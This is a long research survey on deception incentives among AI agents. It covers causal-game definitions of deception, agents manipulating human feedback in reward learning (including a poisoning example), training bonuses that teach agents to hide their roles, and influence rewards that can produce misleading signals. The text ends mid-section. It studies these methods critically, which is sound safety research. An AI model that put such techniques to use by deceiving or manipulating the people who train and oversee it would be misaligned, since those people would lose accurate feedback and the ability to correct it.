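1. Influence incentive. Replace the AI's policy with one that is not a best response, and let the human respond optimally to the new policy. The AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if some replacement changes that decision whichever best response the human picks. Replacing "always help" with honesty does so: the human now shuts down half of all AIs instead of none.
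2. Signalling incentive. Add an arrow to the graph so that the human sees the AI's type. The AI has an incentive to signal its type if the influence incentive then disappears at every equilibrium. It does, because the human now leaves on exactly the aligned AIs, whatever they do.
3. Deception incentive. Keep the AI's original policy, let the human see the type, and let it respond optimally. The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if there is a signalling incentive and the human now acts differently. Again it does, shutting down half of all AIs when it previously shut down none.

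"Signal" has an unusually broad meaning here that covers both informing the human about the AI's type and keeping the human uninformed. An AI that always helps therefore has an incentive to "signal" its type, even though its behavior reveals nothing about that type.

The second step separates influence through information from every other kind. An agent that charges a toll at a bridge still influences travellers who know everything about the bridge, so it has no signalling incentive. Suppose the agent also lies about what is on the far side. The toll would still influence travellers who knew the truth, so under the definition the agent has no signalling incentive and therefore no deception incentive, even though it is lying. The definition is broad in other respects, but it can miss deception by an agent that also influences its target in another way. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that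 they cannot separate the two purposes in such cases without modelling beliefs explicitly.

### Truthful policies and the two theorems

Ward and colleagues call the signaller's policy truthful about a variable if the target acts as though it had observed that variable, whichever best responses the other players choose. In the Shutdown Game, a signaller that helps only if it is aligned has a truthful policy, unlike one that always helps.

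Their first theorem concerns two-player games in which the signaller has an incentive to signal a variable. In such a game, the signaller has an incentive to deceive the target about that variable if and only if its policy is not truthful.

The restriction to two players is needed because of the phrase "whichever best responses". When the target is the only other player, all its best responses to the signaller earn it the same payoff. If one of them does as well as a fully informed target would, they all do, so the signaller's policy is truthful. An equilibrium without a deception incentive therefore cannot include an untruthful policy.

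This argument can fail when there is a third player, because what the target learns may also depend on what that player does. Suppose the AI receives a small reward for helping, whatever its type. An informant knows the type, is indifferent between reporting it and keeping quiet if the AI helps, and prefers to keep quiet otherwise. In one equilibrium, the AI always helps, the informant reports, and the human acts correctly. Nobody has deceived the human, but the AI's policy is not truthful, because the informant could equally well have kept quiet, and the human would have learned nothing from the help alone. This gap matters in practice because most multi-agent training involves more than two agents.

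The second theorem is that truthful signalling is best for a target if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. Seeing an extra variable can't lower the best payoff the target can get, and a truthful signaller puts the target in the same position as seeing the variable would.

The theorem requires every path in the graph from the signaller's decision to the target's payoff to go through the target's decision. Pfeffer and Gal's manipulation pattern requires a path that avoids the target's decision, so the theorem never applies where that pattern exists. When the condition fails, truth may not be best. For example, an accurate report can take so long to read that the target would have done better without it.

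### Deception as a side-effect

The AI gains from the human's mistake in the Shutdown Game, but not in SmartVault, which Ward and colleagues adapted from an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI watches a vault and reports on whether a diamond is still inside, which is as likely as not. The AI gets 1 for a precise prediction in coordinates that no human can interpret, and 0 for saying plainly whether the diamond is there. The human gets 1 for judging correctly whether it is there.

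At every equilibrium, the AI gives coordinates and the human must guess, averaging 0.5 instead of 1. The AI therefore passes all three tests: a plain report would change the human's guess, it would not do so if the human could see into the vault, and a human who could see inside would guess differently. By this definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about the diamond.

Yet no path runs from the human's guess to the AI's payoff, so Pfeffer and Gal's tests find only a direct effect. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) describes a stricter notion from work on single agents, the control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it can gain reward by affecting that variable, which requires a path from its decision to the variable and on to its reward. The AI in SmartVault therefore has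 no control incentive over the human's guess. By contrast, an agent has an influence incentive over anything that changes as a result of the agent doing what is best for it.

SmartVault therefore supports a broader claim than the original influence account: an agent can leave others misinformed simply because informing them would lower its reward. Removing every path from the human's decision to the AI's payoff would not prevent this. It is less clear that this counts as deception, since the human knows that the coordinates are unreadable and need not believe anything false. Ward and colleagues suggest using control incentives to distinguish intentional deception from side effects, and Ward and co-authors later proposed defining deception in terms of belief and intention.

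The intelligence-report game, in which an AI controls a report that it has not read, stretches the definition in another direction. The AI gets 1 if the human does not launch and −1 if it does. The human gets 1 for launching when an attack is coming or holding back when none is, and −1 otherwise. The two cases work out as follows:

| Chance of an attack | AI's choice | AI gets if it passes the report on | AI gets if it withholds it | Human gets with the report | Human gets without it |
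|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Withhold | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 70% | Pass on | −0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about the attack. In the second, it has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive, because its policy is truthful. Both rows have the same graph, payoff rules and AI goal. The AI is truthful when the truth makes a launch less likely, and a small change in the odds around 50% would reverse its policy. Finding no deception incentive in one setting is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be truthful in another.

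The first row counts as deception only because the definition is based on truthfulness, meaning that the target ends up acting on the facts. Ward and colleagues contrast this with honesty, meaning that an agent accurately signals what it has itself observed. Under a definition based on honesty, the AI would not count as deceptive, because it never saw the report. But an agent could then evade the definition by manipulating its own beliefs, for instance by avoiding evidence, and reporting them honestly. Ward and colleagues defend the wider definition for safety-critical systems, where a guarantee that no deception incentive exists should cover as many forms of deception as possible. They concede that this generality makes the definition worse at describing what a particular agent is doing.

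### Interfering with the feedback that trains another AI

The same graphs apply when an AI has to learn its goal from a person. In the reward-learning setup that Ward studied, a human and an AI share a payoff that depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, and the AI infers them from what the human does. A path therefore runs from the preferences through the human's decision to the AI's. This is Pfeffer and Gal's signalling pattern with no conflict of interest.

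Two such pairs in one environment do create a conflict. If the first AI can change what the second human does, it can change the goal that the second AI learns, and so how the second AI behaves. The incentive follows a path from the first AI's decision, through the second human's decision and the second AI's decision, to the first AI's reward. Ward's graph test for manipulation also requires a path from the first AI's decision to the second pair's reward.

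*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) presents the problem named in its title and a possible solution. Ward's informal summary illustrates the problem with a game in which two humans, each paired with an AI, want different mixes of two vaccine types. Each human states a preference, and then the AIs make vaccines. One AI can poison the other pair's human, who then gives no feedback, so the other AI never learns which mix to make. The example shows that an agent can corrupt another's learning without sending a false message.

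By this stage, the definition of manipulation had changed to an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target worse off, whereas a cooperation incentive leaves the target better off. This distinction matters for training methods that reward agents for influencing one another. A commenter on the summary objected that almost any message to a group lowers somebody's expected payoff, so nearly all communication with groups would count as manipulation. The objection seems right for large groups, unless the definition specifies whose payoff counts.

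The proposed solution is the shared value prior, an assumption built into each agent that all humans have similar preferences. An AI can then learn about its own goal by observing the other pair's human. It will interfere only if changing that human's action is worth more than observing the action the human would otherwise have taken, and the prior makes that observation more valuable.

When Ward (2022) posted the summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah objected that this could only be a temporary solution, because observation becomes less valuable as the AI learns its goal, and at some point manipulation is worth more. Ward had listed this problem himself and replied that he was not sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested looking for ways to keep the agent uncertain for longer, such as modelling preferences that change over time. The summary also lists other weaknesses. The assumption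 may be false, and a threat can be informative as well as manipulative, because the target's response reveals what it values. An AI might also interrogate the human to extract as much information as possible. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with many humans to learn from could leave just enough of them alone to learn its goal and manipulate the rest.

A theorem in the summary shows that, in the worst case, manipulation prevents an observer from learning anything about a target's preferences from its behaviour. In this case, the manipulator can make any target behave in any way and does not care which targets it pushes into which behaviour. The result holds even if the manipulator does not interfere, as long as the observer cannot tell whether it has. If some targets are harder to push than others, and the observer knows how they differ, their behaviour still carries some information.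 The result resembles the uninformative defence in the war game, except that the manipulator destroys the information, rather than the agent whose preferences are in question.

People can also have an incentive to influence an AI by distorting the feedback they give it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn from several people's ratings when those people may misreport to pull the system towards their own preferences. It shows that existing methods give raters a reason to misreport, and that one strategic rater can make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad for the group. It also shows that any method that removes this reason performs, in the worst case, *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters.

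### Applying the definitions to agents that learn

Ward and colleagues define every incentive relative to a Nash equilibrium. Games with hidden information often have many equilibria, as the war game does, and an agent may have an incentive to deceive at some but not others. Ward and colleagues hoped to narrow the set with stricter notions of equilibrium, which exclude implausible threats or beliefs.

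Learning agents may also never reach an equilibrium. For example, a target may still trust signallers after they have started to bluff every time. If that trust is not a best response, the definitions do not apply. They can therefore describe bluffs that a well-adapted target tolerates, but not the more damaging deception of a target that has not yet adapted.

The calculations are also hard to scale. For a single agent, one can check for a control incentive by looking for a path in the graph. Ward and colleagues offer no comparable test for their influence, signalling and deception incentives, so one has to solve the game, then solve it again with the target better informed. No known algorithm finds Nash equilibria efficiently in general. A program can check for Pfeffer and Gal's patterns quickly, without solving the game, but the patterns show only that an incentive is possible.

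A smaller difficulty is that saying a decision "would have been different" requires separating the effect of a changed policy from random variation. Structural causal games, the subject of *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), do this by moving all the randomness into separate background variables, so that those variables and the agents' choices determine everything else in the game.

Both approaches assume that the graph is correct. A designer who thought of Alice's route only as a way to reach her goal would leave out the arrow from her route to Bob's decision, and so would find no incentive for her to mislead him. Path-specific objectives, which remove an agent's reward for effects along a chosen causal path, also depend on a correct graph. Long interactions can also make the graph unwieldy. Antos and Pfeffer's board game had no fixed last round, so its full diagram was infinite,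 and they analysed only the first four rounds.

More recent work has also used causal graphs to plan deception and to guard against it. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which each agent can investigate a variable, change it, or plant misinformation about it. An agent that later investigates a variable with planted misinformation sees the planted value instead of the true one. The motivating example is the party game Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players. Claiming to be the detective can change how people vote without changing anyone's role.

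To choose among these actions, an agent searches a tree of possible sequences while tracking what evidence each player has. It can aim to maximise its own payoff, minimise its opponents' payoffs, or maximise the difference. The model builds on separate work on causal decision networks, not on MAIDs or Ward and colleagues' definitions. It includes deception as an available move from the start, so the search determines when to deceive rather than whether the payoffs would give rise to deception. In the model, planted misinformation always reaches an agent that investigates, whereas the target in a signalling game can learn to discount what it sees.

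Fritzen and colleagues report no experiments, and they note that the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents and actions. They expect the method to be more useful for broad choices, such as whether to bluff at all, than for individual moves in a game as complicated as Mafia.

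## The view that deceiving requires a model of what the other believes

Fritzen and colleagues' planner can time a lie because it tracks what evidence each player has seen. According to the third account of deception, an agent needs something like this tracking to mislead others for more than a move or two. An agent that learns only from reward can find out how well a series of actions turned out, but not why observers reacted as they did, or that a wasteful move now would make a later one look innocent. It will therefore rarely discover an extended deception, even if its payoffs favour one.

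Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to represent what others know, want and believe. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* treats it as a requirement for successful lying, citing experiments in which children who lied better also did better on story tasks that need theory of mind. That is only a correlation, but Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, cite more direct evidence from Ding and colleagues, who taught children theory-of-mind skills and found that the children then began to deceive.

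In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) divide the requirements for deception by artificial agents into motivation and capacity. Motivation means that the deceiver gains from certain actions by the target, as the influence account describes. Capacity is some means of changing the target's decisions. They accept that a deceiver can sometimes acquire this capacity without modelling beliefs, by learning which inputs produce which responses, but this typically requires a target that does not adapt. The signaller in the war game learned to bluff against such a target. The belief-modelling account is therefore most relevant to targets that adapt and to deceptions that take many steps.

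### Rescue the General

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game in which deception should take many steps. Rescue the General is a hidden-role game, like Werewolf or Among Us, in which players conceal which side they are on. In its main scenario, six soldiers move around a grid of 32 by 32 tiles:

- Four blue soldiers know the direction of a general and must drag the general to the edge of the map. Moving the general takes two of them.
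- One red soldier does not know where the general is and must find and shoot the general.
- One green soldier harvests trees and has no stake in the general's fate.

Red sees six tiles in each direction, and the others see five. Red can also see the team of any soldier in view, but green and blue know only their own team, so blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who their teammates are. Each soldier has an individual colour, which lets others remember what it did earlier. Soldiers can move and shoot but cannot send messages, so any deception has to be in how they behave.

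| Event | Red gets | Green gets | Blue gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Blue rescues the general | −10 | 0 | 10 in total |
| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue receives part of its 10 early, for reaching the general and for each step towards the edge.

### A bonus for looking like someone else

Aitchison and colleagues gave some red players an additional reward, which they called Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM). It depends on how an observer who follows Bayes's rule would change its belief about a player's role after seeing an action. The change is given by the Bayes factor:

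ρ = π\*(*a*) / Σ π_z(*a*) *P*(*z*)

Here π\*(*a*) is the probability that a player with the agent's true role would take action *a*, π_z(*a*) is the same probability for role *z*, and *P*(*z*) is the observer's current belief that the agent has role *z*. After seeing the action, the observer multiplies its belief in the true role by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes the true role look less likely and negative if more likely.

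The agent has to estimate everything in this formula from the observer's point of view. It needs to predict what the observer thinks the agent can see, since the same action may look innocent or guilty depending on that. This requires second-order theory of mind, a belief about another's belief about oneself. For example, a red player that shoots towards the general gives itself away if blue knows that red can see the general, but the shot may reveal much less if blue does not know the general is there.

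As an example with invented numbers, suppose a blue soldier watches a red one and knows only the team sizes. Of the five other soldiers, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so it believes the soldier it is watching is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6.

| Red's action | Probability if red | If green | If blue | Average over roles | Bayes factor | Bonus | New belief in red |
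|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a tree | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Shoots at a soldier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.78 | −1.02 | 0.56 |
| Anything else | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The average in the first row is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. The Bayes factor is 0.1/0.22, or about 0.45, and the bonus is −log 0.45, or about 0.79. Red gets a bonus for walking to a tree because lumberjacks do this far more often than assassins do.

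The bonus disappears if the observer already knows that the player is red. The belief in red is then 1, so the average over roles is just the probability for red, the Bayes factor is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A player that nobody is watching also has almost nothing to gain or lose, because the observers have no new evidence to update on, so red is free to act like red when alone. In practice, Aitchison and colleagues added up the bonus over the other living players but kept only a random tenth of those out of sight.

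The formula also limits how much red can gain. If red follows the probabilities in the table, its average bonus is 0.1 × 0.79 − 0.5 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 0.41, or about −0.27. Red could raise this to zero by behaving like a randomly chosen soldier from the other two teams, but it can go no higher if the observer is right about red's policy and about what red can see. In that case, the average of log ρ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative. Against such an observer, BBM can only train red to conceal its role, much as the penalty on mutual information trained Alice to conceal her goal. Red can average a positive bonus only if the observer is mistaken about red's policy or about what red can see, and limited vision makes such mistakes possible.

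### What the red players learned

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of four runs, each run lasting 300 million interactions between agent and game. The agents in both groups learned to predict roles and actions, including what others predicted about them, but only the red players in the second group received the bonus. In early tests, the bonus made up about a quarter of their reward. To compare the groups fairly, they had each run play against opponents from all eight runs.

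| Measure at the end of training | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability on players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Blue identified roles less accurately when red had trained with the bonus, though the intervals overlap and each comes from only four runs.

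Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew its own role and otherwise just counted team sizes would average 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. This is doubtful, because 0.659 lies within the confidence interval for blue's observed average of 0.617, and it is unclear how they calculated it. Assigning a probability of 1 to one's own role and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to each other player's possible roles gives an average over the six players of about 0.45 with the geometric mean, which the paper reports, or 0.53 with the arithmetic mean. Both are below 0.617, which would mean that blue still learned something from watching.

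Red's score improved, but red still lost nearly every game. Under the scoring rules, an average of −8.71 means red killed the general in at most about 6% of games, and −7.21 means at most about 14%. The improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up doing about as well.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Blue learned to act honestly in both groups, which makes sense because blue soldiers have to recognise each other. Green started out honest but, surprisingly, became more deceptive during training, with no bonus for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, that blue therefore became hostile to anyone who looked green, and that green survived by looking like something else.

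### Why red did not learn to deceive from the game's own rewards

Aitchison and colleagues offer two explanations for the red players' honesty. Deception may have been worth less to red than expected, or effective deception may have been hard to learn. Only the second explanation supports the view that agents need a model of others' beliefs to deceive them.

The scores slightly support the second explanation. Players with the bonus did better against the same pool of opponents, so ordinary red players had failed to find a better policy that was available to them. But the bonus may have helped for reasons other than deception, for example by discouraging red from shooting too early. And since even the deceptive players lost most of their games, deception cannot have helped very much. A more direct test would be to train red with the bonus, remove it, and continue training. If red kept deceiving,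 deception would have been profitable but hard to find.

Green learned to mislead observers from the task reward alone, which is a problem for the strong version of the account. But "deceptive" here means only that green would have earned a positive bonus if it had been eligible. A green player that moved like a blue one for some unrelated reason would score the same. The explanation Aitchison and colleagues suggest also fits best in the runs where red had the bonus, because without it red did not learn to pose as anyone.

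Aitchison and colleagues use the network that predicts others' beliefs only to calculate the bonus during training, then discard it. The trained red player chooses its moves from its own observations, with no explicit estimate of what blue thinks. If the account is right about this game, it explains how agents learn to deceive, but the trained agent may not need a model of anyone's beliefs to do so.

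### Letting the task decide what others should believe

BBM always rewards an agent for hiding its role, whether or not hiding helps it win. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, kept the model of observers' beliefs but removed the fixed reward for misleading them. Their method, D-BOS, has three steps:

1. The agent estimates each observer's belief about its role and uses Bayes's rule to calculate how the next *k* actions would change that belief.
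2. A separate network learns how much task reward the agent can expect when observers hold particular beliefs.
3. Training adjusts the agent's policy towards actions that lead observers to the more valuable beliefs.

The agent can therefore learn to hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies, if both help it to win. But errors in its estimates of their beliefs add up as it looks further ahead. Sane and colleagues prove that if the agent misjudges the log-probability of an action by at most ε at each step, its estimate of an observer's belief can be off by up to 2*k*ε after *k* steps.

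They compared this method with BBM and with ordinary training on the task reward, using the same basic learning algorithm for all three. The games were Rescue the General and a five-player version of Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage missions without the other three players identifying them.

| Training method | Win rate in Rescue the General (red) | Win rate in Avalon (spies) |
|---|---|---|
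| Task reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| D-BOS, one step ahead | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| D-BOS, three steps ahead | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| D-BOS, five steps ahead | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| D-BOS, one step ahead, estimating what each observer sees | not reported | 0.557 ± 0.048 |

BBM did worse than ordinary training in both games, the opposite of what Aitchison and colleagues found in 2022. Sane and colleagues explain that an agent that tries to look innocent at every step behaves so cautiously that observers notice. The win rates alone can't confirm this explanation. The gap may also be noise, because the ranges here are standard errors and BBM trails ordinary training by only about one standard error of the difference in each game.

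The best Avalon result is stronger evidence for modelling beliefs. Spies that estimated each observer's view separately won 56% of games, compared with 34% for spies trained in the ordinary way, and this gap is several times its standard error. In a third game, where players collected coins and their roles changed frequently, D-BOS gained little. All of these agents trained together, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents.

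According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), BBM works well inside its game but has "near-zero ecological validity" elsewhere, because it needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles, separate observable actions, and opponents who reason about role probabilities. The last requirement is less strict than it sounds, since the observers in Rescue the General did not explicitly use Bayes's rule and Aitchison and colleagues still found it a useful approximation. The need for a short list of possible roles looks harder to avoid.

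### Deception and scepticism at different depths of reasoning

The experiments so far trained agents by trial and error. Other researchers have built theory of mind into agents and calculated what they do. In the 2023 study by Alon and colleagues, a buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller who saw the choice then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer purchases one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the buyer's distances to them and their prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

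Each agent in the study assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does:

- Level −1 buyer: takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the walk, ignoring the seller.
- Level 0 seller: assumes such a buyer and infers its preferences from its choice.
- Level 1 buyer: predicts this inference and chooses its fruit partly to influence the price.
- Level 2 seller: expects the trick and discounts the choice accordingly.
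- Level 3 buyer: tries to get round the seller's suspicion.

A simplified case without randomness in the agents' choices shows why the level 1 buyer deceives. Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and worth 1, while the orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. A naive buyer takes the orange and gains 1. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 8 and charges 8 for it, so the buyer gains another 1, for a total of 2. A level 1 buyer takes the apple instead and loses 1. The seller concludes only that the apple is worth more than 2, and its best price for each fruit is 5. The buyer then buys the orange and gains 4, for a total of 3.

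The buyer deceived the seller because it was rewarded for getting a low price and could predict how the seller would interpret its choice. It received no separate reward for misleading the seller. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind is not sufficient and that the deception also requires a conflict of interest. Their result does not show that theory of mind is necessary, since they did not test whether a buyer could learn the same deception from experience.

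The level 2 seller models the buyer as a level 1 agent, which takes a very close apple whether or not it likes apples. The seller therefore ignores that choice and prices both fruits equally. A buyer that walks to the distant fruit still reveals a strong preference. The level 3 buyer can manage only small deceptions, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away. In this game, deception appears with the level 1 buyer and scepticism with the level 2 seller, and further levels add little. They also require more computation, since the number of planning problems grows exponentially with depth.

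Reasoning too deeply can backfire. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. Some simple senders make random offers. Others start at nothing and raise their offers after each refusal, up to a limit.

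A level 0 receiver can usually tell these senders apart from the first offer. It refuses low offers from the second kind to push them up, but accepts them from the random kind because refusing would not raise later offers. A level 1 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which the other simple senders would almost never make, and then offers the minimum that the receiver will accept. Every sequence of offers is equally likely from a random sender, so the receiver never sees evidence that it is wrong.

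A level 2 receiver recognises the pose and responds with one of its own, refusing low offers so that the sender takes it for a more demanding type. But it expects every sender to be sophisticated, so it needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random one, while the level 0 receiver needs two. It also misreads the simple sender whose offers start at nothing. It concludes that refusing is pointless, so it accepts poor offers that it could easily have improved and never discovers that refusing would work.

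In these models, a target cannot represent an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does, but it can still notice that something is wrong. In the other 2024 paper, Alon and colleagues gave shallow reasoners a detector for behaviour that does not fit any opponent they can model. When the detector is triggered, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, which might mean leaving the game at some loss to itself. The threat of this switch makes deception less profitable, and the deeper reasoners exploited these agents less in both a bargaining game and a game of pure conflict. So a target may be able to protect itself from a deceiver without understanding the deception.

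### Targets who know only averages

A target can also be easy to deceive without being wrong about how often others lie. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) defines deception as choosing actions that induce mistaken inferences in order to exploit them. Its targets know only how another player behaves on average across situations. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) requires these averages to be correct and assumes that targets adopt the simplest theory consistent with them. Ettinger and Jehiel compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation.

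Suppose a sender reports to a receiver in twenty rounds, and the tenth matters far more than the rest. Half of all senders always tell the truth. The other half are malevolent and tell the truth nine times, then lie from the tenth round on. After each round, the receiver finds out whether the report was true. A receiver who knows this pattern still thinks, after nine true reports, that the sender has a 50% chance of being malevolent. A coarse reasoner knows only that malevolent senders tell the truth in 45% of rounds. It calculates that such a sender would be truthful nine times running with probability 0.45⁹, or about 0.0008. It therefore becomes more than 99.9% confident that the sender is honest just before the tenth round, when a malevolent sender first lies.

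This also helps explain why reward alone might not teach a long deception. A sender that chose between truth and lies at random would tell nine truths and then a lie only once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to try sequences at random, because a sender could first learn to lie in the tenth round and later learn that early lies make the receiver suspicious. But it would still have to learn the value of nine honest reports from a reward that comes much later.

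Human senders do find this tactic. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019) had people play a twenty-round game of this kind, in which each receiver faced either a machine that always told the truth or a human who gained when the receiver was wrong. Senders told the truth until the key round and then lied much more often than standard equilibrium theory predicts, and those who did so earned more on average. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, but the model takes as given which situations people lump together. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) lists explaining these groupings as one of the next steps for the theory. An explanation would help predict which learning agents this tactic could fool.

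## Does rewarding influence produce cooperation or manipulation?

Some training methods reward an agent for changing what other agents do. They give the same reward to a partner that offers good advice and to a sender that tells the truth nine times so that the receiver will believe a lie in the tenth message. The best-known experiments with such a reward produced cooperation. Other experiments, including one that used nearly the same measure of influence, produced agents that mislead or sabotage their teams. The experiments differ in how the influenced agents can respond.

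### The influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed paying agents for their causal influence on one another's actions. (The published version appeared in 2019.) An agent *k* receives

*r* = α*e* + β*c*

where *e* is the ordinary reward from the environment, *c* is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. To find *c*, the method compares two probability distributions over another agent *j*'s action. One is the distribution given what *k* actually did. The other is the average of the distributions that would have followed from each action open to *k*, weighted by how likely *k* was to take it. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, added up over all the other agents:

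*c* = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j) ]

Here s_j is what *j* observes, and ã runs over *k*'s possible actions.

Suppose *k* walks east or west equally often. When *k* walks east, *j* follows with probability 0.9, and when *k* walks west, *j* goes east with probability only 0.1. On average *j* goes east half the time. If *k* walks east, its influence reward is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

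The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If *j* ignored *k*, the two distributions would be identical and the reward would be zero.

Agent *j* gains by following the signal if there is an apple to the east and wastes the trip if there is nothing there. The influence reward is 0.37 nats in both cases, because the formula has no term for whether the signal was true or for what *j* earned. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that agents receive this reward whether or not the influence benefits them or their targets.

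Averaged over many steps, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Strouse and colleagues also used mutual information when they trained Alice, but between her actions and her goal, so she could earn the bonus only by revealing something true. An agent can earn the influence reward if the other agent responds to its actions, whether or not those actions reveal anything true. The influence reward also differs from the influence incentive that Ward and colleagues defined, because a designer adds the reward to the game's existing rewards, while the incentive is a property of the game's graph and payoffs.

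### Cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents, each of which sees only part of the map. Agents score 1 point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. Every agent does better if all cooperate, but each has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the agent it hits.

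There were three experiments:

1. Influence through actions. Some agents received the influence reward and the rest did not. The training software calculated the reward from the other agents' actual policies.
2. Influence through messages. Each agent also sent one symbol per step from a small vocabulary, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol.
3. Influence without shared information. Each agent learned its own model of how the others respond and used that model to calculate its reward, so no central software needed access to everyone's policy.

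The table gives the final collective reward. It includes an earlier method, inequity aversion, for comparison. Inequity aversion penalises agents for earning much more or less than the group, so agents need to see one another's rewards.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
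| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence using the agent's own model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary training in both games, though none beat inequity aversion in both.

One Cleanup run shows how an agent can earn the influence reward by being informative. Most agents wandered about while waiting for apples, but the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after one. A second agent could not see the apple, but it saw the first agent move and changed its plans. At another moment, the influencer did not head for the apple patch, which signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this code to the waggle dance of bees. Nobody had rewarded the agent for signalling truthfully, but its movements were informative because it moved only towards apples.

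In a simpler test, one agent was shut in a box, and another could either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. An agent rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box. With the influence reward, the agent opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. This confirms that the reward works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the reward favours kindness, because the most influential action available happened to be a kind one. In Harvest, an agent could also earn the influence reward by using the beam to scare others away from its apples.

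The totals are an imperfect measure of cooperation. Jaques and colleagues report the best settings they found for each method, with five random seeds each. They also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer harvester raises the total. A high total can also hide exploitation. When they trained agents directly on the group's reward in Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 gave at least one agent zero or negative reward. The influence agents still scored higher when the measure accounted for equality, which makes it less likely that their gains came from exploiting a few agents.

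### The argument that listeners will follow only useful messages

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others through its actions in a non-cooperative way. They argue that messages are safer because nothing forces a listener to act on them, and because the part of the listener that chooses actions learns only from environmental reward. The listener will therefore learn to respond to messages only if responding earns it more reward, so a speaker must send something useful to gain influence.

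The war game shows which part of this argument is correct. The table below gives the signaller's average influence reward and the target's average payoff for four signalling policies when nine in ten signallers are strong. It compares a fixed target, which attacks if and only if it sees a retreat, with one that adapts to the signaller's policy.

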